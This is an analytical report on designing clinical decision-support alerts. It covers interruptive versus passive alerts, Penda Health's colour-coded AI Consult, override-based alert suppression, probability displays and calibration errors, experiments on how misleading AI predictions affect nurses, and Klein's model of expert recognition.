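The clinicians at Brigham thought alerts should be more disruptive when the risk is higher. They accepted a pop-up that stops their work when a patient could be seriously harmed, but wanted routine reminders to appear as flags in the chart. They also tolerated more false alerts for serious conditions, and admitted to clicking through pop-ups when busy with something urgent. Only four of them had answered an email sent to about 444 clinicians, and colleagues suggested the other 11, so people with strong opinions about alerts may be over-represented.

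Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows why a condition's severity alone is a poor guide to setting alerts. The clinicians said that because sepsis is so dangerous, an alert for it should be sensitive even if it is often false, but they rarely found the hospital's existing sepsis alerts accurate or informative.

A simple cost model helps to explain this. Let p be the probability that the problem is real, H the harm that a prompt response would prevent, and k the extra cost of interrupting someone. Let a₁ be the chance that the user acts on an interruptive alert and a₂ the chance that they act on a passive one. Interrupting is worthwhile when

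p × H × (a₁ − a₂) > k.

The risk is p × H, so a deadly condition may not justify a pop-up if it is very unlikely. A pop-up is also pointless if users dismiss it as readily as they ignore a flag, because a₁ − a₂ is then close to zero. A pop-up is more disruptive (higher k) for a doctor writing urgent admission orders than for one catching up on notes.

With severity tiers, only the most serious alerts get the most disruptive display. Khan and Schnipper cite a study by Paterno and colleagues in which tiering increased acceptance of both severe and moderate drug-interaction alerts. Brigham bought most of its current alerts as a bundle from vendors, without tiers.

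Users may never see a passive alert. One clinical lead at Brigham said there were at least ten ways to look up which drugs a patient had received, so a flag on one screen would miss everyone who used another. Designers often choose pop-ups because they can be sure users will see them.

### Changing the recipient and the timing

Another way to spare doctors is to send the alert to a colleague. Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng (2019), in *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*, reviewed 39 articles from 2007 to 2017 on how often prescribers accepted different designs of medication alert. They counted an alert as accepted only if the prescriber changed the prescription. Some studies looked only at clicks in the pop-up, while others also searched the patient's record for later changes. In the three studies that used both methods, searching the record gave acceptance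 rates about twice as high on average. In one, the rate was 18% from clicks alone and 47% after searching the record.

Hussain and colleagues therefore compared designs across only the 22 studies that searched the record. Prescribers accepted 38.7% of advice from pop-ups and 61.6% of advice delivered in other ways. Of the seven alternatives to pop-ups, four sent the alert to a pharmacist, two used fax or post, and one gave advice only when the prescriber asked for a review. Sending alerts to pharmacists was the only design that appeared to increase acceptance. Tiered alerts, shortcuts for common corrections and requiring a reason for overriding an alert showed no clear advantage, despite the favourable result from Paterno and colleagues.

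The gap of 23 percentage points may not be due to design alone, because there were only seven alternatives and the studies took place in different hospitals with different alerts. Pharmacists also filter alerts, so a pharmacist who discards nine weak warnings and phones the doctor about the tenth will probably have a high acceptance rate. The doctor gets fewer interruptions, but the pharmacist still has to read all ten alerts and may become fatigued instead.

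There is better evidence that alerts to pharmacists change what patients receive. *The evidence for the effectiveness of safety alerts* (2013) reviewed five studies, all with positive results. In one, pharmacies dispensed dangerous pairs of drugs 31% less often after the alerts began. In a randomised trial of alerts based on both prescriptions and laboratory results, 33% of the targeted prescriptions were inappropriate with the alerts, compared with 49% under usual care.

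Some alerts reach the wrong person or appear at the wrong time. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes a reminder to check a patient's home medicines on hospital admission that also appeared when an outpatient provider opened the record. Another version appeared if a physician started the check before the pharmacist had finished their part. Correcting these faults does not cause clinicians to miss problems.

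Clinicians at Brigham suggested batching non-urgent alerts, or showing them in the afternoon when doctors write their notes. Batching replaces many interruptions with one but delays every alert in the batch, so it suits a reminder about a catheter better than a warning about falling blood pressure. Late data entry also delays alerts. If a nurse records vital signs an hour late, an alert based on them will be at least an hour late.

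### Penda Health's colour-coded alerts

AI Consult combines tiers, passive alerts and careful timing. Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, built the tool with its medical-records vendor, using OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. It checks the work of clinical officers, who deliver most of Kenya's primary care after three years of training and a one-year internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes and tests the tool. OpenAI funded the study and helped analyse and report it, and the research team included staff from both Penda and OpenAI.

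In an earlier version, clinicians had to press a button to get advice, and did so in only about 60% of visits. The new version runs automatically. When a clinician fills in an important field, such as the notes, diagnosis or medications, and moves on, the software sends the record so far to the model. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick, yellow as a bell that the clinician may open or ignore, and red as a pop-up that they must acknowledge before continuing. They can still keep their original decision.

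Penda developed much of the design through testing. It first tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. The first version had no green tick, so clinicians waited in case an alert was coming. Penda set the boundaries between colours by putting definitions and examples in the model's instructions. Missing vital signs trigger a red alert. Missing details of the patient's history also did at first, but Penda relaxed that rule because it produced too many red alerts.

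Testing also uncovered a loop of pop-ups. Sometimes a red alert about an earlier step appeared while the clinician was still typing notes. When the clinician acknowledged it, the software treated this as leaving the notes field and sent the unfinished notes to the model. The model could then return another inappropriate red alert, and acknowledging that one could repeat the cycle. Engineers fixed the loop by changing the software so that acknowledging an alert no longer sent the notes to the model.

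The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians at each clinic access to the tool. The tool ran silently for the other clinicians to show what alerts they would have received. Physicians who didn't know which group a visit belonged to then rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits.

In the main study period, which began in March, clinicians with AI Consult made 32% fewer errors in taking the patient's history, 10% fewer in ordering tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. They made about one fewer treatment error for every 14 visits. However, the raters saw only the written record, and AI Consult led clinicians to write longer notes, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. The median visit also took longer, at 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0.

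At first, clinicians often did not act on the red alerts. In both groups, 35% to 40% of visits ended with at least one red result unresolved, although only one group could see the alerts. One infant with low oxygen died after the tool produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Korom and colleagues could not determine whether the clinician had seen them, because red alerts did not yet appear reliably.

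Penda then made the software faster and began coaching clinicians. It appointed respected colleagues to promote the tool and told each clinician how their rate of unresolved red alerts compared with others'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the rest. The share of visits that triggered a red alert on the first check also fell, from 45% to 35%, which suggests clinicians learned to avoid common mistakes. The study can't separate the effect of the coaching from that of the faster software, but the pop-ups alone had done little in the first month.

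The yellow alerts were useful too. Physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits that ended with a red result for treatment, 54% of those that ended with yellow and 34% of those that ended with green. A tool that showed only red alerts would not have flagged many of these errors. In NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), a clinical officer said that a yellow alert had prompted her to listen to a baby's heart, which led to the discovery of a heart defect. But the 34% error rate means that a green tick does not guarantee that the treatment was correct.

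### Suppression learned from past overrides

Instead of writing rules by hand, a hospital can train a model to predict which alerts users will override and then hide those alerts. *Impact of Computerized Physician Order Entry* cites a model that predicted overrides with 91% to 96% accuracy. High accuracy is easy to reach when doctors override most alerts. If they override 90%, a program that always predicts an override is 90% accurate, but it would hide every alert. Graafsma, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts*, found ten studies of AI methods for improving medication alerts in hospitals. Only two had put the AI-based alerts into practice, and none had tested its model on data from outside the original setting.

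One objection to training a model on overrides is that it will learn to hide alerts that users were wrong to ignore. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts* also warns that such models may perpetuate poor clinical decisions. In Nanji and colleagues' study, doctors overrode most kidney warnings, usually wrongly, so a model trained on those overrides would learn to hide the warnings.

A later trial of AI Consult found a similar problem. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and found no significant difference in treatment failure. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinical officers fully followed 19.5%, partly followed 57.3% and did not follow 23.2%. The panel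 considered the clinician's decision unjustified in 71.6% of cases. The officers had seen the patients, so some may have had good reasons that weren't in the records. Even so, a model trained on their responses could learn to hide a lot of good advice.

The objection is therefore right about models trained on raw overrides, and more data of the same kind won't solve the problem. Suppression also removes evidence that could correct it, because users can't respond to an alert they never see. It is safer to train on overrides that reviewers have judged appropriate and to exempt the most dangerous problems from suppression. A model can also suggest a rule for people to check instead of hiding alerts itself. *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence* uses a model this way to find missing exclusions, such as the one for hospice patients.

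A hospital that suppresses alerts automatically should keep generating them without displaying them, and have clinicians review a random sample. The sample needs to be large. If one hidden alert in 1,000 would have prevented serious harm, reviewers would have to examine about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

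## Showing a probability instead of a yes-or-no alert

A yes-or-no alert looks the same to a nurse whether the model's estimate of how likely a patient is to have a problem is just above the threshold or far above it. A likelihood alert shows more of that estimate. It may use several levels, such as yellow for a possible problem and red for a probable one, or show the probability itself.

The figures Edelson and colleagues published for the Epic Deterioration Index show how much information a single threshold can hide. The table again applies them to 10,000 observations, but shows scores between the two cut-offs in yellow and scores above the higher one in red.

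| Alert | Number | True alerts | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 712 | 29 | about 4% |
| Red | 185 | 27 | about 15% |
| Both, shown as one alert | 897 | 56 | about 6% |

A red alert is more than three times as likely to be true as a yellow one. If the display showed both in the same way, the nurse would know only the average probability that an alert is true.

The difference matters when a ward can respond in more than one way. Suppose a missed deterioration is 30 times as bad as a needless check on the patient, but only ten times as bad as a needless call to the intensive care team. By the formula given earlier, a check is worthwhile above a probability of about 3% and a call above about 9%. A nurse who has only the alert to go on should check every flagged patient and call the team about the red ones. With a single alert at 6%, she would check every flagged patient but wouldn't call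 the team about any of them.

If ward staff are considering only one response, a yes-or-no alert set at the probability that warrants it works as well as showing the probability itself. Extra probability levels are therefore useful only if staff can respond to them differently.

### Experiments for and against

In the classic experiment, *Likelihood Alarm Displays* (Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz, 1988), people did a tracking task while colour-coded or spoken alerts indicated how likely a signal was in a second task. According to Wickens and Colcombe, the likelihood alerts didn't affect tracking, but they improved performance on the second task when the tracking was difficult.

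Bustamante and Bliss found a similar benefit with their simulated engine monitor. Students with a likelihood alert answered fewer alerts overall than students with a yes-or-no alert, but they answered more of the true ones and fewer of the false ones. The difference was clearest under high workload, which makes sense because a busy person can't answer every alert and can use the likelihood levels to decide which to ignore.

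*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) describes an earlier experiment in which people answered about 70% of yes-or-no alerts. With a likelihood alert, they answered 99% of the red alerts and 31% of the yellow ones, or 47% of all alerts. Ignoring the yellow alerts was usually right, because 71% of them were false. A manager who looked only at the overall response rate would miss this and conclude that the likelihood alert had made the cry-wolf effect worse.

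Their own experiment tested whether more alert levels help more. Forty-four students ran a simulated chemical plant while doing subtraction problems, and they couldn't inspect the containers themselves. The detector flagged 68 of every 100 containers, and 43% of those alerts were true. One group saw all 68 as red alerts, while the other groups saw them divided into two or three colours.

| Group | Alert | Number | Share true | Number answered |
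|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels (green, red) | Red | 68 | 43% | 38 |
| Three levels | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Yellow | 52 | 29% | 12 |
| Four levels | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Amber | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| | Yellow | 34 | 18% | 1 |

Students made the most wrong decisions with two levels and the fewest with four. The improvement came from fewer needless repairs. The number of missed faults, which would be the more dangerous error in a real plant, did not fall significantly.

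Students lost the same number of points for a needless repair as for a missed fault, so the best policy was to answer only alerts with at least an even chance of being true. With two levels, that meant ignoring all 68 alerts and making about 29 errors. With either three or four levels, it meant making about 17 errors. The fourth level therefore couldn't improve the best possible score, but it helped students get closer to it because they almost stopped answering yellow alerts when only 18% were true. If students chose at random among alerts of the same colour, their response rates imply about 35 errors with two levels, 22 with three and 18 with four.

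Wickens and Colcombe found no such benefit in two experiments with 12 student pilots each. Pilots used a two-level conflict alert on one day and a three-level alert on another. The middle level was an amber border around the traffic display or a voice repeating the word "traffic". In the first experiment, tracking errors were about 7% larger with three levels than with two. In the second, which had more false alerts, pilots responded more slowly to the visual three-level alert when tracking was difficult.

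Workload alone can't explain why the results differ. Likelihood alerts helped Bustamante and Bliss's students most when they were busy, but some of the drawbacks for the pilots also appeared only when they were busy.

A more convincing explanation is that the extra levels added more information in the chemical plant than in the pilots' second experiment. In the chemical plant, splitting the alerts raised the share of red alerts that were true from 43% to 88%. In the pilots' experiment, 72% of alerts were true in the two-level version, compared with 71% of top-level alerts in the three-level version. With these thresholds, the pilots had an extra signal to interpret but little reason to respond differently, because a top-level alert was no more trustworthy than before.

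The pilots could also see the other aircraft on the traffic display and judge a conflict for themselves, whereas the students in the chemical plant had only the alert. Being able to check doesn't always make likelihood information less valuable, although it should. *A signal detection analysis of the effects of workload* reports that extra information about the task helped people only if they had a yes-or-no alert. Likelihood information helped people with or without the extra information, especially under high workload.

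One recent result fits neither explanation well. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, asked graduate students to look for knives, guns and other forbidden items in X-ray images of metro passengers' bags. An automatic detector advised them with either two messages ("danger" and "safe") or four, which added "warning" and "possible safe". When the detector was 70% or 80% accurate, the two formats did not differ significantly. When it was 90% accurate, students were worse at telling dangerous bags from safe ones with four messages (a d' of 1.87) than with two, and worse than the detector alone (2.56). At that accuracy, a "danger" message was correct in 89% of cases with four messages and 79% with two, so the extra levels carried information.

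However, the study has only 18 usable datasets, six at each level of reliability, so one or two confused students could have produced the result. Students who used the 90% reliable detector may also have lost accuracy by second-guessing it whenever its output was uncertain, but Zhou's data can't establish that.

### More levels or a stricter threshold

In the chemical plant study, students who saw four alert levels treated yellow almost exactly like green. Wiczorek and colleagues suggested that the students had reduced the four levels to two, with a stricter threshold than the original alert. If so, a stricter yes-or-no alert should work just as well.

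*Do We Really Need More Stages?* (Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey, 2020) compared four designs: yes-or-no alerts with a low or a high threshold, a three-level alert and a four-level alert. Only the four-level and high-threshold alerts helped people distinguish real problems from false ones better than the low-threshold alert did. People also missed the fewest problems with the high-threshold alert, even though the system itself missed more.

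The figures from the chemical plant show how this can happen. Answering 38 of the 68 red alerts at random would leave about 13 of the 29 true ones unanswered. Suppose the detector instead raised an alert only for containers marked red or amber in the four-level version. It would raise 34 alerts, about two-thirds of them true. It would no longer flag six faulty containers, but students who answered all 34 alerts would miss only those six instead of about 13.

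A stricter alert makes more sense when the weaker signals contain few real problems. Dropping the yellow alerts loses about a fifth of the true alerts in the plant, but more than half in the Epic example. A hospital like the one in the Epic example might do better to keep the weaker alerts and show them passively, as Penda Health did with its yellow bell.

### Which number to show

A designer who shows a number has to choose among several that describe the same detector, including its hit rate and its positive predictive value (PPV).

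Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, compared the effects of showing different numbers. Sixty university students had to keep a drifting circle in the centre of a screen with a joystick while reporting any person who appeared in photographs from four simulated drones. A detector called out "danger" when it recognised someone. To check the photographs, students had to leave the tracking screen, and each switch took half a second. A person appeared in 30% of the ten-second trials, but the students weren't told this.

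Each student saw either the detector's overall accuracy, its predictive values for alerts and silences, or its hit rate and correct rejection rate (specificity). The table gives the results for the less reliable of two detectors.

| Information shown | Values | Accepted an alert without checking | Accepted silence without checking | Score out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 74% | 32% | 47% | 10.6 |
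| Predictive values | 54% for alerts, 92% for silences | 18% | 84% | 11.0 |
| Hit and correct rejection rates | 87% and 69% | 33% | 38% | 9.9 |

Across both detectors, students shown the predictive values or the overall accuracy scored higher than those shown the hit and correct rejection rates. Differences in how they responded to alerts were not statistically significant, but students shown predictive values relied on the detector much more when it was silent. They found threats about as accurately as the others and gained their extra points by tracking better. The numbers mainly helped them decide when to look away from the main task.

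Du and colleagues call this reliance more appropriate because students accepted 84% of silences, close to the 92% that were correct (the negative predictive value). This standard is questionable because it amounts to probability matching, which is not the best policy when every silence looks alike. The higher scores are better evidence that relying on silences helped in this task. On a ward where a miss can be fatal, the same rate of reliance could be too high.

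Hit rates are easy to misread because people often confuse them with the positive predictive value (PPV). *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of breast cancer screening with 80% sensitivity, 90% specificity and a base rate of 1%. Only about 7% of women with a positive result have cancer, yet physicians often give the sensitivity as the answer. They give too little weight to how rare the cancer is, an error called base-rate neglect. A display that shows a hit rate of 80% encourages this error, but users don't have to calculate the PPV if the display shows it.

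### Percentages, frequencies, words and drawings

A display can show the same probability as a percentage (8%), a natural frequency ("8 of 100 alerts like this are real"), a verbal label ("low risk") or a drawing, such as an icon array of 100 figures with eight coloured in.

The case for natural frequencies comes mainly from problems like the breast cancer example. Of 1,000 women, ten have cancer and eight of them test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, 99 also test positive, so it is fairly easy to see that eight of the 107 women who test positive have cancer. Du and colleagues cite several studies in which people reasoned more accurately with frequencies than with probabilities. But people had to combine the numbers themselves in those problems, so frequencies may help less when the display already gives the PPV. Du and colleagues showed only percentages and left a comparison with natural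 frequencies to future research.

Verbal labels require no arithmetic, which is why von Felten and colleagues used phrases such as "very rare" to describe how common each disease was. But a label can hide a low probability. CHARTwatch calls patients "high risk", although only 27% of them deteriorated in live use, and a doctor who had never seen that figure might assume that most would. Labels also don't help if they describe the wrong number. Du and colleagues describe a 2004 experiment by Bagheri and Jamieson in which people learned that an automatic monitor's hit rate was "slightly under 100%" or "slightly above 50%". The information had no clear effect on their trust or performance.

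Graphical displays of probability have had mixed results. Du and colleagues also review a 2011 experiment by Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson, in which people used an imperfect aid to tell friendly soldiers from enemies. The display showed the aid's reliability as a pie chart or a random mesh, either combined with the aid's identification or separate from it. People relied on the aid more appropriately with the mesh than with the pie chart, and with the combined display than with the separate one. In a 2017 study by Fletcher and colleagues, however, rings that showed how likely a sonar return was to be a target did not help people distinguish targets from noise.

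None of these experiments compared all four formats on one monitoring task, so we can't rank the formats from their results. A sensible default is to show the PPV as a percentage with the matching frequency beside it, and to test any label or drawing with the people who will use it.

### When the probability is wrong

All of these formats rely on a well-calibrated probability. Models of rare problems are often poorly calibrated because of how developers train them. When only a few per cent of patients have the condition, a model can be highly accurate by predicting that nobody has it. Developers therefore often rebalance the training data until half the cases are positive. They may delete negative cases (undersampling), duplicate positive ones (oversampling) or create artificial positive cases by blending real ones (SMOTE). A model trained this way overestimates the risk because the condition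 is more common in its training data than among real patients.

Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, used ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients to measure how rebalancing affects predictions. They trained several kinds of model on the original data and on data rebalanced by each method, then tested them on data with the original mix of cases. Rebalancing hardly changed how well the models ranked patients. ROC-AUC, the chance that a model scores a random patient with the condition above one without it, typically fell by 0.002 to 0.01. But the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), got worse, rising by 0.029 to 0.080.

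One of the datasets came from an intensive care unit, where 4.6% of patient-days preceded a death within 48 hours. Undersampling lowered the model's ROC-AUC only from 0.89 to 0.88. Andersen and colleagues also report the calibration intercept, which shows how far predictions are too high or too low in log-odds. It was −0.05 for the original model and −3.16 after undersampling. If a model gives a patient a 50% risk, the intercept alone determines the true risk:

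true risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−intercept))

By this calculation, when the display shows a 50% risk of death within two days, the actual risk is about 49% with the original model and about 4% with the model trained on undersampled data. A nurse who saw 50% from the second model would expect death to be as likely as survival, but 24 of 25 such patients would survive.

The same calibration error would do little harm in a yes-or-no alert, because the model still ranks patients well and the hospital can use its own data to choose a cut-off that gives an acceptable number of false alerts. If the tool displays a percentage instead, staff see an incorrect estimate of the patient's risk.

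Correcting for the true base rate, as Elkan's formula does, can correct much of the error. But *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviews simulations by Carriero and colleagues in which recalibration could not always do so. None of the 71 empirical studies in the review's sample reported any measure of calibration. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) recommends recalibrating a rebalanced model whenever its probabilities drive decisions. Andersen and colleagues prefer to train on the original data and adjust the threshold instead.

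A model trained on the original data, without rebalancing, can also display inaccurate percentages. In the same study, one such model, which predicted cardiovascular death, had a calibration intercept of −3.30, so a displayed risk of 50% corresponded to an actual risk of less than 4%. A hospital needs to check the percentages against outcomes in its own patients, whether or not the developer rebalanced the data.

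Unrepresentative training data can also affect people who never see a probability. Von Felten and colleagues asked 46 people in the UK, most of them without medical expertise, to decide from lists of symptoms whether invented patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. Participants answered, saw a model's diagnosis and could then change their answer. They judged 60 cases with a model trained on equal numbers of cases of each disease and 60 with a model trained on data in which about 90% of cases were dengue. They had learned from the introduction that dengue was very rare in Europe.

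When participants were wrong and the balanced model was right, they switched to its answer 55% of the time. With the dengue-heavy model, they did so only 12% of the time. When their own answer was correct and the model's was wrong, they kept it 75% of the time with the dengue-heavy model and 58% with the balanced one, largely because they ignored the dengue-heavy model in general. But its advice still doubled the odds of choosing dengue over a cold, relative to advice from the balanced model. Participants also chose dengue more often as the trials went on, even before they saw the advice, so they seem to have absorbed some of the model's bias.

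The model trained on balanced data did better here only because the other model's data was so heavily skewed towards dengue, a rare disease. Neither model reflected how common the diseases are in Europe, and a probability from the balanced one would still have greatly overstated the risk of dengue. The experimenters also chose the cases so that half of each model's advice was wrong. People might trust a model skewed towards dengue more if it made fewer visible mistakes.

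### How a misleading prediction affects nurses

Even a perfectly calibrated model will give a low risk to some patients who then deteriorate. If it gives 100 patients a 5% risk, about five of them will deteriorate, and their nurses will have seen a reassuring number. The value of a displayed probability therefore depends partly on whether nurses can recognise these patients from the rest of the record.

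Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods tested this at Ohio State University with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses, and published the results in June 2025. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), participants imagined that they were monitoring patients remotely and reviewed ten cases. For each case, they saw a chart of the patient's vital signs, laboratory results and demographic details, and rated their concern from 0 to 10. A good rating was high for a patient heading for an emergency and low for one who wasn't.

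Participants worked under four conditions:

- the chart alone, with no help from AI
- the chart with a percentage, shown as a solid red bar, for how likely the patient was to need emergency care
- the chart with AI annotations that highlighted relevant data
- the chart with both the percentage and the annotations

The cases came from past intensive care patients. Some predictions were accurate, and others were badly wrong. In AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), Morey, Rayo and Woods report that participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

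The decline can exceed 100% because these percentages don't count correct answers. They express the change in concern relative to how well participants distinguished emergency from non-emergency patients without AI. Suppose participants without AI rated emergency patients four points higher than the others on average. If the measure works as a simple ratio, a 60% improvement would widen the gap to 6.4 points, a 100% decline would close it, and a 120% decline would reverse it, with non-emergency patients rated 0.8 points higher. This matches the finding that participants with misleading predictions consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and vice versa.

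Adding annotations to the percentage did not significantly change the results, even when the highlighted data contradicted the prediction. Rayo told Ohio State University that the bar "roundly overwhelmed" the annotations. Annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect, helping when the AI was right and harming when it was wrong.

Misleading predictions led participants to misjudge some patients they would otherwise have got right. According to AI Frontiers, the algorithm struggled with cases that nurses without AI handled easily, so nurses and the algorithm should have been able to correct each other's mistakes. But follow-up analyses suggested that participants didn't reliably recognise when a prediction was wrong. Morey, Rayo and Woods think the prediction changed how participants assessed the patient in the first place. They don't attribute the errors to laziness or to a conscious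 decision to leave the judgement to the AI.

The harm this would do on a ward depends on how often predictions are badly wrong. If 95% of predictions improved judgement by 60% and 5% worsened it by 108%, the average improvement would still be about 52%. A hospital that measured only the average would see a large benefit, even though nurses misjudged one patient in 20. This calculation is only illustrative, because the published figures describe the best and worst predictions, and most real predictions fall in between.

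Most of the participants were undergraduates, and the twelve licensed nurses were too few to show whether experience protects against a bad prediction. None of the participants could examine the patient. In the chemical-plant experiments of Manzey and colleagues, people who could easily check an alert made far fewer mistakes, so a nurse who can examine the patient may recover from a misleading percentage more easily than one who has only a chart. The results apply most directly to remote monitoring centres, where staff can't make that check.

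## How experts recognise situations and how machine advice changes it

In the Ohio State experiment, misleading percentages seem to have changed how nurses assessed patients in the first place. Knowing how experienced people size up a situation without a machine helps explain how a number could do that. The psychologist Gary Klein began studying such judgements in the 1980s by interviewing fireground commanders, the officers in charge at a fire.

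### The recognition-primed decision model

Klein's first study covered 156 decisions that fire commanders made at more than 30 difficult fires. According to Klein (1997), in *Making Decisions in Natural Environments*, the commanders made over 80% of these decisions in less than a minute. They reported that they hadn't compared any options, though Klein and his colleagues had expected them to compare a couple. They recognised what kind of fire it was and knew what to do.

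Klein's account of this, the recognition-primed decision model, has four steps:

1. The commander notices cues, such as where smoke is coming from, and matches the situation to a familiar type.
2. The type brings with it realistic goals, further cues to watch, expectations about what will happen next, and a typical action.
3. If there is time, the commander imagines carrying out the action in this particular building, which Klein calls mental simulation. If the action would work, the commander goes ahead. If it has a flaw, the commander fixes it or moves on to the next most typical action.
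4. If events contradict the expectations, the commander reconsiders what type of situation it is.

*Decision Making in Action* (Klein, Orasanu and colleagues, 1993) describes a fire in a four-storey apartment building. The commander saw no smoke or flames at the front, but through a basement window at the side he saw that the laundry chute was on fire. He thought it was a fire that had only recently started and was climbing a vertical shaft, which crews can put out from above. But his crews reported that the fire had already passed the second floor. He returned to the front, saw smoke coming from under the roof, and realised that the fire must have reached the fourth floor and pushed smoke along the corridor.

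| | First assessment: fire in a vertical shaft | Second assessment: fire throughout the building |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Put the fire out | Get everyone out |
| Cues to watch | How far the fire has climbed | Whether the front stairway is usable |
| Expectation | Crews can get above the fire in time | The fire may spread too fast for a full evacuation |
| Action | Send hoses to the first and second floors | Stop fighting the fire, search for people and call another unit |

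The crews got everyone out, although the fire gutted the building. Their report had contradicted the commander's expectation. Once he saw the fire as a different type, the new goal was obvious, so he never weighed firefighting against rescue.

Klein had also expected commanders to recall particular past fires, but they rarely did. Years of experience had merged the individual cases into a sense of what is typical. This is relevant to similar-case displays, discussed later.

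Later studies found the same strategy elsewhere, to varying degrees. Expert fire commanders used it for 58% of their difficult decisions and novices for 46%. Design engineers, who were under no time pressure, used it for 60%. On US Navy cruisers, the setting for a decision-support display described in the next section, officers compared options in less than 5% of cases.

These figures come largely from what people said about their own thinking, and Klein concedes that he can't rule out unconscious comparisons. They measure how often people relied on recognition, not how often they were right. Klein warns that recognition can lead to tunnel vision, for example when a commander has to work out the worst thing an enemy might do.

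Klein also found that people are more likely to compare options when their information is abstract letters and numbers instead of things they can see or hear. This may be a problem for remote monitoring. A nurse at the bedside can see a patient's colour and hear their breathing, while a nurse at a monitoring centre has to recognise the same illness from a column of figures.

### Recognition in medicine

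In the best-known medical example, described in Kahneman and Klein's *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), neonatal intensive care nurses could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't explain how they knew, but researchers identified a range of cues by asking them about specific incidents. Some of these cues had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings, and the researchers turned them into a training programme.

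Experts can also recognise the wrong problem. Klein and colleagues retell the case of a banker with attacks of severe pain in the left side of his face. An emergency physician suspected work stress. A dentist replaced two decaying fillings, and another performed a root canal. The pain continued until he saw a neurologist, who identified trigeminal neuralgia, a nerve disorder, within five minutes. Each of the earlier clinicians seems to have found a problem familiar from their own work. The neurologist apparently formed an impression no faster than they did, but he knew this type of case.

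*Tool and tutor?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides reading a medical image into several operations: searching the image, noticing features that may matter, separating them from harmless variation, combining them into a diagnosis and judging how confident to be. In a colonoscopy, the doctor also has to steer a camera through the bowel to bring any growths into view. An AI tool can help with some of these operations but not others, which affects who benefits from it.

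### When intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman became known partly for documenting errors in intuitive judgement, while Klein spent his career studying experts whose intuitions were right. They expected to disagree when they wrote a paper together, but they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition.

The first is a regular environment, in which identifiable cues have a stable relationship with what happens next. There are usually some signs that a burning building is about to collapse, but almost none that a share price is about to change, because traders have already acted on any public information. A regular environment can still be uncertain. Good poker players lose many hands, but they learn which bets are favourable.

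The second condition is the chance to learn these regularities through long practice with quick, clear feedback. A professional may have had this chance for some tasks and not for others. One review cited by Kahneman and Klein lists nurses and physicians both among the professions with real expertise and among those without it.

An expert's confidence is a poor substitute for these conditions because it depends heavily on whether the evidence fits together, even if the evidence is weak and repetitive. Designers can therefore unintentionally raise confidence without adding much evidence. For example, a risk score calculated from a patient's vital signs and shown beside them looks like separate evidence that agrees with them, but it mostly repeats the same information.

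Rare events make the second condition very hard to meet. Suppose a nurse uses the invented hospital tool described earlier and looks after five patients on each of 200 shifts a year, or 1,000 patient-days. Ten of those patients deteriorate. The tool catches nine, misses one and raises 99 false alerts. The nurse has 99 chances a year to learn that an alert can be false but only one to learn that the tool can miss a deterioration, and she may never hear about that one if she has gone home by the time it happens. It is not surprising that people become sceptical about alerts but still trust the tool when it raises none.

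Her feedback may also mislead her, because good care can prevent the harm an alert correctly warned of and so make the alert look false. Kahneman and Klein give a grimmer example, an early 20th-century physician who seemed to have a gift for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He was infecting them himself by examining their tongues without washing his hands.

Algorithms tend to do better than people in these conditions because they apply weak cues consistently. In a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, algorithms were more accurate than clinicians in 63, about as accurate in 65 and less accurate in eight. This is a good argument for having a tool estimate the risk of a rare event. But users won't necessarily know when to overrule the tool, since that is also a skill that needs feedback. A hospital could provide some of that feedback by telling nurses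 what happened to the patients they were worried about and to those the tool missed.

### What machine advice does to recognition

Machine advice can affect recognition before a person has considered whether to follow it, for example by directing their attention. Software for colonoscopy draws a box around a suspected polyp, and the doctor looks there. This helps if the doctor would have missed the polyp, but the doctor may search less elsewhere. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy with AI, and a mammography study in which readers detected less when they expected AI support. Expecting help may be enough to make people search less thoroughly.

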